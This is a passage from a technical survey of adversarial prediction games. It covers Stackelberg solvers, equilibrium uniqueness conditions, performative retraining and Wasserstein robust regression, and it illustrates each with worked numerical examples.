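For any real model, the last term on the left is 0, so the inequality means that the model's error is at least μ. By the S-lemma, the largest such μ is the lowest achievable error, not just a lower bound on it. In the running example it is 0.356. The program has only two unknowns, μ and λ, and its matrix is the same size as the one in a single step of the bisection. In all the paper's tests, once the solver has found μ and λ, the learner recovers w by solving a system of linear equations.

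Wang and colleagues then used two changes of coordinates to simplify the matrix into an arrow shape, with non-zero entries only on the diagonal, in the last row and in the last column. For an arrow-shaped matrix, the condition on the eigenvalues splits into about 2n separate inequalities and one that links them. The result is a second-order cone program, a convex problem that is much easier to solve than a semidefinite one because the work per solver step grows with n instead of n³. But to change the coordinates, the learner has to compute all the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of a matrix with n + 1 rows before the solver can start.

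On synthetic data with 1,000 records and 2,000 features, bisection took 7,496 seconds, the single semidefinite program 178 seconds and the cone program 0.371 seconds. The paper describes the cone program as over 20,000 times faster than bisection, but the factor falls to about 9,700 when the 0.405 seconds for the eigenvalue computation is included. The gain is slight on small problems, such as a dataset of 1,599 red wines with 11 features, where the semidefinite and cone programs took about the same time.

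### Least squares on a sphere

At larger sizes, the eigenvalue computation dominates. In a later test with 30,000 features, it accounted for 912 of the cone program's 991 seconds. In 2022, Wang and colleagues avoided it with a change of variables. They replaced w and α by a vector u and a number c:

u = 2w / (√γ(1 + α)), c = (α − 1)/(α + 1)

These definitions imply that α/(1 + α) = (1 + c)/2 and w/(1 + α) = (√γ/2)u. Putting both into the formula for the new predictions gives

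(αz + Xw)/(1 + α) = ((1 + c)/2) · z + (√γ/2) · Xu

The right side has no fraction in the unknowns and is linear in u and c. The two cannot vary freely, however. Since ‖w‖² = γα,

‖u‖² + c² = (4α + (α − 1)²)/(1 + α)² = 1

The learner's problem is therefore an ordinary least-squares problem whose solution must lie on a sphere of radius 1:

minimise ‖(√γ/2)Xu + (c/2)z − (y − z/2)‖² subject to ‖u‖² + c² = 1

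The learner recovers its model using the stereographic projection w = √γ · u/(1 − c). The model w = 0 is at the bottom of the sphere, where c = −1. Models with ‖w‖ = √γ are on the equator, and the top corresponds to infinitely large weights, which would let the adversary hit every target. The method works only if a best model with finite weights exists.

With one feature, the sphere is a circle. In the running example, the learner's error becomes

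0.5 + 4.5c² + 0.125u² + 1.423cu − 0.158u

The two minima, at about (u, c) = (0.99, −0.15) and (−0.99, 0.16), are almost opposite each other because reversing the signs of both u and c changes only the last term. That term subtracts about 0.16 at the first point and adds about 0.16 at the second, which accounts for nearly all of the difference between 0.356 and 0.668.

### Why a global solution is possible

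A sphere is not a convex set, and a solver that only moves along its surface can get stuck. Adding λ(‖u‖² + c² − 1) to the error avoids this. The term is 0 on the sphere, so it doesn't change the error there. Elsewhere it bends the function upwards if λ is positive and downwards if λ is negative. If the sum is convex over the whole space and its lowest point lies on the sphere, no other point on the sphere has a lower error.

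Wang and colleagues state the resulting test for a global minimum. Collect u and c in one vector r, and write the error as rᵀHr + 2gᵀr plus a constant. A point r is a global minimum if some λ satisfies three conditions:

- (H + λI)r = −g, so r is a stationary point of the sum
- H + λI has no negative eigenvalues, so the sum is convex
- ‖r‖ = 1, so r lies on the sphere

In the running example, the sum is convex, as the second condition requires, if λ is at least −0.012. The better minimum satisfies the first condition with λ = 0.066, which also meets the second. At the worse minimum, the first condition requires λ = −0.090, which is too low for the second. Both points satisfy the KKT conditions for the sphere problem, so identifying the best one requires checking the eigenvalues.

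A suitable λ always exists because this problem has only one quadratic constraint, the case the S-lemma covers. With several quadratic constraints, a suitable λ may not exist. The semidefinite and cone programs, which search for λ directly, rely on the same reasoning.

Engineers had studied nearly the same problem, the trust-region subproblem, for decades, so Wang and colleagues could use existing solvers. The better of the two they tried is a Lanczos method. It repeatedly multiplies the vector g by H and solves the sphere problem within the small space that these vectors span, enlarging the space until the answer is accurate enough. It doesn't need to store or factorise H, because it can multiply by the data matrix instead, in time proportional to that matrix's number of non-zero entries, N. A version with a small random perturbation comes within ε of the lowest error in time of order N/√ε,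 up to logarithmic factors.

The other solver, a Riemannian trust-region Newton method, moves along the surface of the sphere. According to the paper, this method may miss the global minimum, and it was slower than the Lanczos method in every large test.

The best model for the training records may differ from the one the learner would choose with unlimited data. Li and Liu (2024) study this estimation error for the sphere method in *Error Analysis of Spherically Constrained Least Squares Reformulation in Solving the Stackelberg Prediction Game*. Wei and colleagues report that Li and Liu prove the error is bounded if the data follow certain probability models. The bound depends on the assumed distribution, whereas the three-condition test applies to any dataset.

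### The ADMM solver of 2026

Wei and colleagues solve the sphere problem with the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), which splits a hard problem into easy steps. The algorithm keeps a correction vector v and two copies of the unknown point: r, which may lie anywhere, and s, which must lie on the sphere. Each round has three steps.

1. Set r to the point that minimises the squared error plus a penalty on the distance between r and s + v.
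2. Set s to the point on the sphere closest to r − v.
3. Add the remaining gap, s − r, to v.

Only the first step takes much computation. It requires solving a system of linear equations, but the matrix is the same in every round, so the algorithm factorises it once and reuses the factors. If the data are very sparse (almost all entries are 0), the factors can be sparse too, and each round is fast.

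The paper describes the algorithm as globally optimal. Its convergence proof shows only that the algorithm approaches points satisfying the KKT conditions, and the paper then argues that every such point is a global minimum. The running example contradicts this when γ = 0.1 and the penalty in the first step has a weight of 5, a value for which the paper reports fast convergence. If the algorithm starts with s at u = −1 and c = 0, and with v = 0, it settles at w = −0.37, which is not a global minimum. The eigenvalue condition would reveal this, but the algorithm does not check it.

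On wine, housing and insurance data, the solver's error differed from that of the cone program by less than 0.01%. A user who needs certainty can check the smallest eigenvalue of H + λI after the solver finishes, or use the cone program instead.

### Runtimes

| Method | 1,000 records, 2,000 features, dense (2021) | 15,000 records, 30,000 features, sparse (2022) | Same size and sparsity (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
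| Bisection | 7,496 s | – | – |
| One semidefinite program | 178 s | – | – |
| Cone program | 0.371 s, plus 0.405 s for eigenvalues | 991 s | 342 s |
| Riemannian Newton | – | 2.171 s | – |
| Lanczos | – | 0.037 s | 1.347 s |
| ADMM with one factorisation | – | – | 0.684 s |

The 2021 and 2022 tests ran on a 2.2 GHz Xeon processor and the 2026 tests on an Apple laptop with an M4 chip, so only times in the same column are directly comparable. In the sparse tests, one entry in 10,000 was non-zero. The penalty weight was γ = 0.01 in the 2021 tests and γ = 0.1 in the 2022 and 2026 tests.

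In the 2026 column, ADMM is about 500 times faster than the cone program and twice as fast as the Lanczos method. The Lanczos time is hard to explain, because the method became 36 times slower between 2022 and 2026 on a problem of the same size and sparsity, while the cone program became almost three times faster, as one would expect on a newer machine. Wei and colleagues do not comment on the difference. At its 2022 speed, the Lanczos method would be 18 times faster than ADMM.

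The older Lanczos method was also faster than ADMM in many of the 2026 paper's comparisons. In the sparsest data, one entry in 10,000 was non-zero, so a record with 30,000 features had about three non-zero features on average, far fewer than the number of different words in a typical email. Even on this data, the Lanczos method was faster when there were many records. With 90,000 records and 30,000 features, it took 2.779 seconds, while ADMM took 8.972. When Wei and colleagues raised the share of non-zero entries to one in 1,000 and then one in 100, the Lanczos method was faster at every size they tested. At one in 1,000, for example, with 15,000 records and 30,000 features, it took 1.053 seconds, while ADMM took 26.245.

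On dense data, the newer methods' speed advantage over the cone program is much smaller. With 20,000 records and 10,000 features, the cone program took 31.1 seconds, ADMM 16.5 and the Lanczos method 16.1. On this evidence, the Lanczos method is the safer first choice, and ADMM is worth trying when the data are extremely sparse and have at least as many features as records.

### Differentiating through the response

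The sphere methods work only for linear models with squared losses. For other games, the learner can follow the gradient of its own loss, as in ordinary training, provided that it takes into account how the adversary's response changes with w. If the model is linear and the adversary's loss is smooth and convex, differentiating the equation for the new score s gives the gradient directly:

∇s = (x − ℓ′(s)w/γ) / (1 + ℓ″(s)‖w‖²/2γ)

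Ordinary training uses ∇s = x, which treats the data as fixed. In the running example with w = 1 and γ = 1, this gives the first record a slope of 1. The true slope is 1.5 because a larger w also strengthens the adversary's pull towards its target.

*Gradient Methods for Solving Stackelberg Games* (Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2019) covers models where the adversary's best response has no formula. It starts from a fixed attack, takes T gradient steps to improve the adversary's objective, and treats the result as the best response. Each step depends on the learner's choice, so the derivative of the final attack with respect to that choice follows from the chain rule, which can be applied forward or backward through the steps.

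The backward method runs all T steps, then works back from the last step to the first. Computing one gradient takes about T times as long as evaluating the players' objectives, however many numbers each player controls. Its memory use grows with T because it has to store every intermediate attack.

The forward method updates the derivatives alongside the attack and does not need the earlier steps. But its running time also grows with the number of values the adversary can change. It must also store one derivative for each pair of a learner's parameter and an adversary's value, which is impractical if both numbers are large.

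Naveiro and Ríos Insua timed the forward and backward methods on a toy game in which the players choose equally long lists of numbers and the attacker's best response is to copy the defender's list. With T = 40, the forward method's running time grew in proportion to the length of the lists, while the backward method's stayed roughly constant. They recommend the backward method as long as the stored attacks fit in memory.

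Both methods assume that the adversary has a single best response, which is not guaranteed with a neural network, and that the simulated steps converge to it. Even with an accurate gradient, the learner can end at a local minimum. For example, in the two-record game with γ = 0.1, gradient descent with small steps from w = −0.1 ends at w = −0.37.

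## How to check for a stable equilibrium in other orders of play

The solvers in the last section assume that the learner commits to a model first and knows the adversary's costs, so it has a single function to minimise. If the players choose at the same time, or keep reacting to each other, the learner needs to find an equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither player can do better by changing only its own. Whether an equilibrium exists, and whether there is more than one, depends largely on the penalty weight γ and on how strongly the learner penalises large weights in its own model.

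### Two players who choose at the same time

In *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012) keep the players and penalties of the 2011 game but let neither player see the other's choice. The learner minimises its average loss plus (β/2)‖w‖² and treats the changed inputs as fixed. The adversary minimises its average loss plus the distance penalty and treats w as fixed. At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can lower its own total by changing only its own choice. A learner who moves first also considers how a different w would change the inputs, so the two games usually have different solutions.

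At least one equilibrium exists under these conditions:

- Both losses are convex and have two continuous derivatives.
- Both penalties are strongly convex, which means that they curve upwards at least as much as some fixed parabola.
- Both players choose from convex, closed and bounded sets.

The squared distance and the squared length of w are both strongly convex. The paper bounds the sets by confining w and the inputs to balls so large that the limits have no practical effect.

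### When there is exactly one equilibrium

The uniqueness theorem adds three conditions:

- The two losses have the same second derivative at every score, for every label.
- The penalty weights satisfy β · ρ₊₁ > τ² · Σᵢ aᵢcᵢ / (λ_w λ_x).
- Either each record matters equally to both players, or the slope of the adversary's penalty for one record does not depend on how the adversary changes the others.

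Here aᵢ and cᵢ are the importance of record i to the learner and to the adversary. The aᵢ sum to 1, and so do the cᵢ. The numbers λ_w and λ_x are the smallest curvatures of the two penalties before they are multiplied by their weights β and ρ₊₁. The number τ is the largest possible size of ½(L′ + ℓ′), where L′ and ℓ′ are the slopes of the two players' losses at the same score.

If all n records count equally and both penalties are squared distances, then λ_w = 1, λ_x = 1/n, Σᵢ aᵢcᵢ = 1/n and ρ₊₁ = 2γ. The number of records cancels, and the second condition becomes

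2βγ > τ²

With logistic losses, τ is always below 1, so 2βγ ≥ 1 is enough. At γ = 4, for example, the learner needs a β of at least 0.125. The Nash support vector machine uses a smoothed hinge loss, for which τ can equal 1, so it needs 2βγ > 1.

The condition comes from the curvature of the two objectives. Take one record with one feature and let s = w·x̂. The learner's objective has the slope L′(s)x̂ + βw in w, and the adversary's has the slope ℓ′(s)w + 2γ(x̂ − x) in x̂. At an equilibrium inside the permitted sets, both slopes are zero. Suppose there were two such equilibria. Move in a straight line from one to the other, changing w at the rate p and x̂ at the rate q, and add p times the learner's slope to q times the adversary's. The sum is zero at both ends, and in between it changes at the rate

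k(px̂ + qw)² + βp² + (L′ + ℓ′)pq + 2γq²

where k is the second derivative that the two losses share. If this rate is always positive, the sum can't be zero at both ends, so a second equilibrium is impossible. The first term is never negative. The other three add up to a positive number for every direction of travel if 2βγ is greater than the square of ½(L′ + ℓ′). If the losses had different second derivatives, the first term would no longer be a perfect square and could be negative.

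In a zero-sum game, L′ and ℓ′ cancel, and any positive β and γ give a unique equilibrium. For spam, the learner wants a high score and the sender wants a low one, so with logistic losses the slopes partly cancel and their sum stays between −1 and 1. For legitimate mail, both want a low score, and the sum can approach 2. The strictest requirement therefore comes from legitimate mail, where the players agree. Players with a common interest can often settle on more than one arrangement, as drivers can all keep left or all keep right.

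The condition involves the product of β and γ, so a learner facing an adversary with a small γ can restore the guarantee by penalising its own weights more. Brückner and Scheffer published an earlier uniqueness theorem in 2009, but Kanzow found a flaw in its proof. The proof showed that two matrices each had eigenvalues with positive real parts and relied on their sum having them too, which does not follow.

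The new condition is sufficient but not necessary. Brückner and colleagues tested it by drawing 400 emails ten times and running two algorithms from different random starting points. One algorithm computes each player's best response to the current pair of choices and moves both players part of the way there. The other moves both players downhill, using slopes measured at a trial point ahead of the current one. When the condition held, both algorithms reached the same model every time, and they still did when 2βγ was only a quarter of the required value. At larger violations, some runs did not converge or moved toward different equilibria. The paper's text gives these violations as factors of 8 and 16, but the plot's legend gives 16 and 64.

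### What goes wrong when there are several

The two-record example has three Nash equilibria when γ = 1 and β = 0. Substituting the adversary's best response into the learner's least-squares condition gives

9w³ + 13w² − 4w − 5 = 0

The solutions are w = 0.63, −0.59 and −1.49, where the learner's errors are 0.15, 4.88 and 1.10, respectively. In the first equilibrium, the adversary moves the inputs to 2.07 and 2.78. In the third, it moves them to −1.08 and −0.77, and the negative weight makes the predictions positive.

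Neither player sees the other's choice, so they may prepare for different equilibria. The table shows the learner's error for the first and last equilibria.

| | Adversary expects w = 0.63 | Adversary expects w = −1.49 |
|---|---|---|
| Learner plays w = 0.63 | 0.15 | 9.02 |
| Learner plays w = −1.49 | 54.6 | 1.10 |

A mismatch hurts the adversary too. If the learner plays 0.63 but the adversary expects −1.49, the adversary's total cost is 37.7, compared with 6.1 if it had expected 0.63. Brückner and colleagues warn that such mismatches can lead to arbitrarily high costs for both players, and argue that playing a Nash equilibrium is rational only if the equilibrium is unique. A learner who moves first avoids this problem because the adversary can see the model.

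Either penalty can remove the extra equilibria. With β = 1 and γ = 1, only one equilibrium remains, at w = 0.59, where the learner's error is 0.17. With β = 0 and γ = 8, there is also only one. We can't use the theorem to confirm either case without limits on w and the inputs, because the slopes and τ grow without bound under squared losses.

### A learner who is unsure of the adversary's costs

So far, both players have known each other's costs. Großhans, Sawade and colleagues (2013), in *Bayesian Games for Adversarial Regression Problems*, give the learner only a prior, a probability distribution over the parameters of the adversary's goal. Guo, Jordan and Lin (2021), in *A Variational Inequality Approach to Bayesian Regression Games*, extend this work. In their version with squared losses, the adversary minimises

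cᵢ(w·x̂ − z)² + ‖x̂ − x‖²

for record i. The adversary knows cᵢ and the learner does not. Dividing the expression by cᵢ shows that the penalty weight for this record is γ = 1/cᵢ, so the learner is in effect unsure of γ.

The adversary's strategy is now a plan that specifies the changed inputs for every possible set of costs. At a Bayesian equilibrium, the plan is a best response to w for each set of costs, and w minimises the learner's expected loss against the plan.

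The learner can't replace the prior with its average. Suppose that w = 1, that half of all adversaries have c = 0 and never change anything, and that the other half have c = 2. An adversary moves the prediction a fraction c/(1 + c) of the way to its target, so the average fraction is one third. An adversary with the average value, c = 1, would move it half of the way. A learner who trains against that adversary prepares for a larger shift than the average one and ignores how much the shift varies between adversaries.

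Guo and his co-authors express the equilibrium as a variational inequality, which holds when no permitted change in either player's choice reduces that player's loss to first order. There is exactly one equilibrium if the permitted sets are bounded and the players' slopes are strictly monotone. Strict monotonicity is the test from the curvature argument, averaged over the prior. It requires the weighted sum of slopes to increase along every line between two pairs of choices. The uniqueness theorem of Großhans and colleagues covers squared losses, and the later result by Guo and his co-authors also covers other smooth convex losses, such as the logistic. Anyone who uses the later result still has to verify monotonicity for their own losses and prior.

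When the adversary has a squared loss, Guo and colleagues substitute its best response into the learner's objective and minimise the result over w. This gives the solution for a learner who moves first, because the learner now accounts for its own influence on the inputs, although they present it as a way to compute the Bayesian equilibrium. In the running example, if the prior puts all its weight on γ = 1 and β = 0, the procedure gives w = 0.626, whereas the nearest Nash equilibrium is at w = 0.635.

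This affects how to read their experiment on Spambase, a public dataset of 4,601 emails. They used ten random splits with 500 training and 500 test emails each, and drew the adversary's costs from Gaussian, gamma and lognormal priors. Their method had lower prediction error than ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on w), a Nash strategy based on the prior's mean, and the 2013 algorithm. Ridge regression and the Nash strategy did relatively well when the prior's variance was small but poorly when it was large, which supports modelling uncertainty about the costs. But the advantage over the 2013 algorithm may come partly from solving a different game.

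### Players who randomise

In *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning* (Rota Bulò, Biggio and colleagues, 2016), the learner draws w from one probability distribution and the adversary draws the changed inputs from another. Each player chooses the parameters of its own distribution to minimise its expected cost. The idea is that attackers who don't know the exact filter must make more changes to evade it at the same expected rate.

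An equilibrium exists if each player's expected cost is continuous, and quasi-convex in that player's own parameters (it has no separate valleys), and if the parameter sets are convex, closed and bounded. The equilibrium is unique if the costs are also convex and smooth and the slopes satisfy the same kind of condition as in the game without randomness.

A squared-distance penalty discourages the adversary from randomising. If its changed inputs have mean m and total variance v, its expected penalty is γ(‖m − x‖² + v), so randomising adds γv. If the adversary's loss is convex, always submitting the mean input avoids this extra penalty and gives an expected loss that is no higher. The same argument applies to a learner with a convex loss and a squared penalty on w. In such games, the players randomise only if the rules impose a minimum spread on their distributions.

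Even so, a learner may benefit from training against a range of attacks. Rota Bulò and his co-authors report a better trade-off between detection and false alarms than earlier secure classifiers achieved on handwritten digits, spam and malicious PDF files. The advantage also appeared against attacks that differed from the modeled ones.

### Several learners and one attacker

Spammers usually write one template for many email providers. Tong, Yu and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Regression with Multiple Learners*, model this as a game in which N learners choose linear models at the same time. The attacker sees all the models and chooses one changed version of each record to use against everyone. For one record, it minimises

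Σⱼ (wⱼ·x̂ − z)² + γ‖x̂ − x‖²

where wⱼ is the model of learner j. If all the learners use the same w, the sum is N(w·x̂ − z)². Dividing everything by N gives the game with one learner and a penalty weight of γ/N. The attacker gains from N learners but incurs the penalty only once. In the running example with w = 1 and γ = 1, a single learner has an error of 1.25. If four learners use that model, each has an error of 3.2.

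As in the game with one learner, the attacker's best response has a formula. Substituting it into the learners' objectives leaves a simultaneous game among the learners. Each learner weights its loss on attacked records by the probability of an attack, and its loss on unchanged records by the probability of no attack.

The formula contains the inverse of a matrix that depends on every learner's model, which makes these objectives hard to analyse. Tong and colleagues therefore replace each learner's loss on attacked records with an intended upper bound. The bound adds two terms: the loss that learner i would have if the attacker took only the other learners into account, and

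‖z − y‖² ‖wᵢ‖⁴ / γ²

The second term penalises large weights, especially when γ is small or the attacker's targets are far from the true labels. The approximating game always has a symmetric equilibrium, in which all learners choose the same model. This equilibrium is unique, and the learners can find it by solving a convex optimisation problem.

The bound does not always hold as stated, even for one learner. With w = 1, γ = 10 and a single record with x = 1, true label y = 0 and target z = 10, the attacker moves the input to 20/11, or about 1.82. The learner's loss is then 3.31, but the bound is only 1 + 1 = 2. Doubling both terms would make the bound valid. The uniqueness result is unaffected because it concerns the approximating game, but the approximate objective can understate a learner's true loss.

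Despite the approximation, the equilibrium models in the paper's experiments were much more robust to attacks than ordinary regularised linear regression. The theory assumes that all learners know γ and the probability of an attack, but the experiments also cover cases where they do not.

### Retraining after every response

Many organisations deploy a model, wait until people have reacted, and retrain it on the new data instead of solving a game. Perdomo and colleagues analyse when this process converges. In their credit-scoring model, a high score means a high predicted risk of default, so applicants want a low score. The applicants' loss is again linear, so each applicant's features shift by −w/2γ. Two properties of the learner's loss determine how strongly the next model depends on the current one. Let m be the minimum rate at which the slope of the loss rises as w changes, and let B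 be the maximum change in this slope when an input moves by one unit.

Compare two models that are a distance d apart. The inputs that they produce differ by d/2γ. The slopes of the learner's loss on those inputs therefore differ by at most Bd/2γ. Since the slope rises at a rate of at least m, the two retrained models are at most

(B / 2γm) · d

apart. If γ > B/2m, the factor in brackets is below 1, and each round of retraining brings the models closer together. Retraining then converges to the same stable point from any starting model. With a factor of ½, for example, ten rounds reduce the distance to the stable point to less than a thousandth of its initial value. In the paper's own notation, the condition is ε < γ/β, where ε is 1/2γ here, γ is m and β is B.

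A stable point is a Nash equilibrium, because the model is the best one for the data it produces and the applicants have responded optimally to the model. Retraining reaches it without the learner knowing anyone's costs. If the loss is convex and the learner adds (β/2)‖w‖², then m is at least β, so retraining converges if 2βγ > B. As in the simultaneous game, the condition is that the product of the two penalty weights is large enough.

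A simple learner shows what happens on both sides of the threshold. It picks a number w as close as possible to the current input x̂, with a loss of ½(w − x̂)², and the original input is x = 1. Both m and B are 1, so the threshold is γ = 0.5. Each new model is 1 − w/(2γ), where w is the previous model.

| γ | Successive values of w, starting at 0 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.625 | settles at 0.667 |
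| 0.5 | 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 | repeats forever |
| 0.25 | 0, 1, −1, 3, −5 | diverges |

Perdomo and colleagues show that none of their theorem's assumptions can be dropped. Retraining can fail if the response to the model is too strong, if the loss is not smooth, or if it is convex but not strongly convex. In their example of the last case, the learner has a linear loss and chooses w between −1 and 1. Retraining keeps moving w from one end of this range to the other, however weakly people respond, because a linear loss has no curvature to limit how far w moves.

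Retraining can reach a stable point even when the condition isn't met. In the two-record example with γ = 1 and β = 0, retraining from the naive model gives w = 1, 0.683, 0.636 and then 0.635, the best of the three Nash equilibria. But if the learner starts at w = −0.7, retraining leads to −1.49, where its error is seven times as high.

### The credit-scoring simulation

Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on 18,357 records from a public credit dataset, about 45% of them from people who had defaulted. Each record has ten features, and applicants in the simulation could change three of them: their use of credit lines and their numbers of open credit lines and real estate loans. These changes did not affect whether they would default. The bank used logistic regression with a squared penalty on the weights, which gave an m of about 0.054.

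When B is at least 2, the theorem guarantees convergence only if γ exceeds a threshold of at least 18. Of the values tested, only the largest, γ = 50, met this condition. Retraining converged within a few rounds when γ was large and diverged when it was too small. In a smaller, two-feature version, the model settled close to the learner's optimum when γ was large and oscillated when it was small.

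The experiments also included a method that takes one gradient step per round instead of retraining fully. Its convergence condition is stricter, and none of the tested values met it, but the method still converged when γ was large enough. B describes the worst case over all records, so a bank could fail the test and still be safe.

The applicants in this simulation all responded exactly as the formula predicts, and the bank saw the whole population in every round. With finite samples, the guarantee for full retraining requires γ to be twice as large. The number of records the proof requires per round also grows exponentially with the number of features, so the finite-sample guarantee has little practical use for a model with hundreds of features.

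### A stable model may not be the best one

Retraining treats the current data as fixed, so a stable point can differ from the Stackelberg equilibrium. In the running example with γ = 1 and β = 0, the Stackelberg model is w = 0.626, with an error of 0.152. The stable point at 0.635 has an error of 0.153.

The gap can be wider. Perdomo and colleagues describe a biased coin whose chance of heads is ½ + μX + εθX, where X is 1 or −1 and θ is the learner's parameter. The learner predicts ½ + θX, and this prediction changes the outcome instead of the inputs. Retraining settles at θ = μ/(1 − ε), where the prediction matches the true chance of heads. The expected squared error is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). With μ = ε = 0.2, retraining settles at θ = 0.25 with an error of 0.1875, while the optimum is θ = 0.33 with an error of 0.1833. The optimal learner exaggerates its predictions because that makes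 the coin more biased and therefore easier to predict.

If the learner's loss changes by at most K when an input moves by one unit, the distance between any stable point and any optimum is at most K/γm. A large γ therefore makes retraining a reasonable substitute for solving the Stackelberg game. Retraining may also be easier, since the learner's error after the adversary responds can be concave in w even when the convergence condition holds.

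If people's responses change abruptly, there may be no stable point. Suppose a learner predicts a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least ½ and 1 if it is lower. Retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever, although the best prediction is ½. Individual applicants' responses change abruptly in this way when decisions are yes-or-no, but the population can still respond smoothly if few people are near the point where they would switch.

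Later work has changed the setting more than the basic condition. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) lets the data depend on the model's predictions instead of its parameters. This suits neural networks, since two networks with very different parameters can make the same predictions and should then get the same response. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2025) develops methods for inference about the stable point, but relies on the original convergence theorem with its smooth, strongly convex loss. The 2026 survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* repeats the original condition and notes that retraining has no convergence guarantee if any of the three assumptions fails.

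## How to train against a penalised worst-case adversary

Most of the adversaries so far have had aims of their own, such as a target prediction or a low spam score. A learner who doesn't know those aims can prepare for a worst-case adversary, whose gain is the learner's loss. For one record, this adversary chooses the changed input x̂ to maximise

(learner's loss at x̂) − γ‖x̂ − x‖²

while the label stays fixed. The highest value it can reach is the record's penalised worst case, and the learner looks for the model with the lowest average penalised worst case. The learner needs no knowledge of anyone's targets, only a value for γ. But if γ is too small, there is no highest value.

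### When the penalty is too weak

Take a linear model with squared loss, and let r = y − w·x be the residual, the error on the unchanged input. The adversary again moves along w, in whichever direction makes the error larger. A move of length D raises the size of the error from |r| to |r| + ‖w‖D, so the adversary's total is

(|r| + ‖w‖D)² − γD² = r² + 2|r|‖w‖D − (γ − ‖w‖²)D²

If γ is greater than ‖w‖², this is a parabola that opens downwards. It peaks at D = |r|‖w‖/(γ − ‖w‖²), where its value is

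r²γ / (γ − ‖w‖²)

If γ is less than ‖w‖², the parabola opens upwards, and the adversary can raise its total without limit by moving further. At γ = ‖w‖² the total is also unbounded, unless r is 0.

With ‖w‖ = 1 and a residual of 0.2, for example, the adversary moves the input by 0.1 at γ = 3, and the penalised worst case is 0.06. At γ = 1.1 it moves the input by 2, and the worst case is 0.44. At γ = 1.01 it moves the input by 20, and the worst case is 4.04. A worst-case adversary always gains from a larger error, whereas an adversary with a target has no reason to go far past it and so has a best response for every positive γ.

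In the two-record example, the inputs are 1 and 2 and each label equals its input, so the naive model w = 1 fits both records perfectly. For any γ of 1 or more, its penalised loss is 0, because any squared error the adversary creates is no larger than the penalty for creating it. Below γ = 1, its penalised loss is infinite, so a weak penalty on the adversary effectively caps the learner's weights. The learner's best choice is then w = γ, with a penalised loss of 5(1 − γ). At γ = 0.25, this loss is 3.75, compared with 5 for a model that ignores x.

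### Growth far away and curvature nearby

*Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (Gao and Kleywegt, 2016) shows that the penalised worst case is infinite whenever γ is below a growth rate κ. For a squared-distance penalty, κ is the increase in loss per unit of squared distance when the input moves very far away. For squared loss and a linear model, κ = ‖w‖². If the loss grew with the fourth power of the error, κ would be infinite and no γ would make the worst case finite, so the penalty has to grow at least as fast as the loss. When inputs cannot leave a bounded region, as with pixel values between 0 and 1, κ is 0 and every positive γ gives a finite worst case.

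A finite worst case can still be hard to find. An adversary that climbs in small steps is sure to reach the highest point if its objective is concave, with a single peak. Let M be the greatest rate at which the slope of the loss can change as the input moves. The loss bends the objective upwards at a rate of at most M, and the penalty bends it downwards at a rate of 2γ. The objective is therefore concave if

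γ > M/2

In other words, the penalty must curve more sharply than the loss. For squared loss and a linear model, M is 2‖w‖², so this is also the condition for the worst case to be finite.

Under the logistic loss, log(1 + e⁻ˢ), where s is the record's score in favour of its correct label, the worst case can be finite even when the adversary's objective is not concave. The loss grows at most linearly with distance, so the worst case is finite for every positive γ. Concavity requires γ > ‖w‖²/8, because M is ‖w‖²/4. If ‖w‖ = 1, γ = 0.05 and s = 4, concavity fails, and the model classifies the record correctly with a loss of 0.018. An adversary that climbs from the original input stops after moving 0.22, where the loss minus the penalty is 0.020. A second peak, at a distance of 9.97, reaches 1.003, about 50 times as high. A learner who trains against the first peak will treat this record as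 safe.

### A price and a budget

Sometimes it is easier to judge how far the data might shift overall than to put a price on each change. A budget ρ caps the average squared distance over the whole dataset. The adversary may then choose any distribution whose squared Wasserstein distance from the training data is at most ρ, which means that some way of moving the data into that distribution costs ρ or less on average. The price and the budget are linked by a duality:

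worst expected loss within budget ρ = minimum over γ ≥ 0 of (γρ + average penalised worst case at γ)

For any γ and any distribution within the budget, the expected loss is at most the average penalised worst case plus γ times the average squared distance, and that average is at most ρ. Every γ therefore gives an upper bound on the damage, so the right side can't be too low. It is harder to show that the best γ gives the exact value.

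Gao and Kleywegt prove this by building distributions that stay within the budget and come arbitrarily close to the bound. They also show that, when a worst distribution exists for n training records, there is one that moves each record to a single point, except that it may split one record's weight between two points. An adversary who can choose any distribution is therefore barely more powerful than one who must move each record to a single point. *A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zhang, Yang and Gao, 2022) extends the duality to any transport cost, any measurable loss and any starting distribution, subject to a technical measurability condition.

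For linear regression, let R be the mean squared residual. The average penalised worst case is Rγ/(γ − ‖w‖²), and calculus gives the best price and the resulting worst-case error:

γ = ‖w‖² + ‖w‖√(R/ρ)

worst-case error = (√R + √ρ‖w‖)²

With R = 0.04, ‖w‖ = 1 and ρ = 0.01, the best γ is 3 and the worst-case error is (0.2 + 0.1)² = 0.09. The table shows the results for other values of γ.

| γ | γρ | Average penalised worst case | Upper bound (sum) | Average squared distance the adversary moves |
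|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.015 | 0.120 | 0.135 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.020 | 0.080 | 0.100 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.030 | 0.060 | 0.090 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.100 | 0.0025 |

At γ = 3, the adversary uses exactly its budget of 0.01. It would exceed the budget with a smaller γ and leave part of it unused with a larger one. At γ = 3, every residual grows by half, so the adversary moves records with large errors furthest and does not move a record that the model fits perfectly.

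A fixed penalty coefficient γ makes the worst-case loss infinite for any linear model with ‖w‖² above γ, whereas a budget keeps it finite for every linear model. The best γ also depends on the model. With the same residuals and budget, increasing ‖w‖ from 1 to 2 would raise the best γ from 3 to 8. If γ is fixed during training, the corresponding budget therefore changes as w changes.

### The link to regularised regression

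Minimising (√R + √ρ‖w‖)² gives the same model as minimising √R + √ρ‖w‖, the root-mean-square error plus a penalty on the size of the weights. Statisticians knew the second problem as square-root regularised regression before anyone derived it from an adversary. Blanchet, Kang and Murthy (2016) proved in *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning* that the adversarial problem and this regression are the same, with regularisation strength √ρ.

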